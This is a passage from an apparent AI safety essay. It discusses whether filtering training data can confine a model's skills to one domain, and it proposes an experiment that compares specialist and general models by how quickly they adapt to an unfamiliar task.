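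Medical knowledge is also easier to withhold than steering skill, because much of it consists of facts that nobody could deduce. Even a brilliant reasoner who had never read about a drug would not know its usual dose. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a passage that contained the answer to a question, the models used it well, because they could still read, compare and draw conclusions. Similarly, a system trained without any text about railways could not list the types of signal, but if it could plan well, it might produce a good timetable once someone gave it the rulebook.

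*Deep Ignorance* tested the filtered models with questions rather than long tasks, so its results don't show how well they could plan in the withheld subject. Removing the ability to plan would also be harder than removing knowledge of specialised biology, which has its own vocabulary that a filter can look for. Planning appears in so many kinds of text, including recipes, novels and computer programs, that filtering it all out would leave little useful training data.

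Filtering could therefore help limit what a general system can do in a particular field, especially where knowledge is hard to obtain. But it leaves most of the system's general steering skill in place. A service of the kind Drexler proposes might be safer without knowledge its job doesn't require, though someone who supplied that knowledge could use its other skills in the new field.

### A direct test of confinement

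Most of these experiments either used bounded domains or began with a general model. To test confinement, researchers would instead train systems to a high level on long, open-ended tasks in one domain, without first making them general, and then see what else the systems could do or quickly learn to do.

Researchers could train one group of models to run simulated warehouses for months at a time, dealing with suppliers, breakdowns, staff and changing demand. Another group would maintain large computer programs. A third would divide the same amount of computing power among many domains. Each specialist would read only text relevant to its work, though even that text would teach it something about language and everyday life. A fourth group would read the same text as the specialists but never practise the tasks, so that researchers could separate the effects of reading from those of practice.

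The researchers would then test all the models on tasks from a domain that none had practised, such as planning a series of laboratory experiments, and give each model a handbook with the necessary facts. If a warehouse specialist still failed, the cause would more likely be a lack of planning skill than a lack of facts, although the researchers would also have to check that it could understand the handbook and use the controls.

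How quickly a model learns would matter even more than its first score. In *Does "generalization" generalize?*, the blogger shash42 argues that generalisation is a matter of degree, and that evaluations should measure how efficiently models adapt through experience. A measure of how much practice a model needs in an unfamiliar domain is harder to prepare for than a fixed test, and the definition of confinement requires such a measure.

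The result would be an estimate of *s*. If a model with no relevant training needed 1,000 practice tasks to become competent in the laboratory and a warehouse specialist needed 50, the specialist's earlier training would have saved 95% of the practice. Its skill would have been barely confined to warehouses, even if it scored zero when first tested in the laboratory. If the specialist needed 800 tasks, most of its skill would have been specific to warehouses. Comparing the specialist with models that had only read the text would show how much of the saving came from practice at steering.

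Xi and colleagues have already tried part of this design on a small scale. They trained agents in one environment until the agents stopped improving, then trained them in another. An agent that moved from WebShop to TextCraft eventually scored 82.5% on TextCraft, compared with 80.9% for one trained only on TextCraft, and the first agent's WebShop score hardly changed. But both agents started from the same general model, and only their final scores were compared. Two agents can reach the same score even if one needs ten times as much practice, so it would be more useful to measure how long each took to reach a score chosen in advance.

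Their results also show why the experiment would need many models. Agents that practised in BabyAI and then with the search engine scored 15.6 points higher on TextCraft than agents that did the same training in the opposite order, although neither group had practised TextCraft. That difference is several times the average transfer between environments. If the researchers trained only one warehouse specialist and one software specialist, they could easily mistake the effect of an incidental training detail for a fact about the two domains.

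The specialists might never become good at their own jobs. Dealing with suppliers requires some understanding of people, and a model that had read only about warehouses might understand too little about them to learn from practice. If teams that tried hard to succeed kept failing in this way, that would be evidence that open-ended work needs broad training, but it wouldn't show how broad. To find that out, researchers could add other subjects to the training one at a time until the specialists succeeded, then measure how much skill those additions had given them in everything else.
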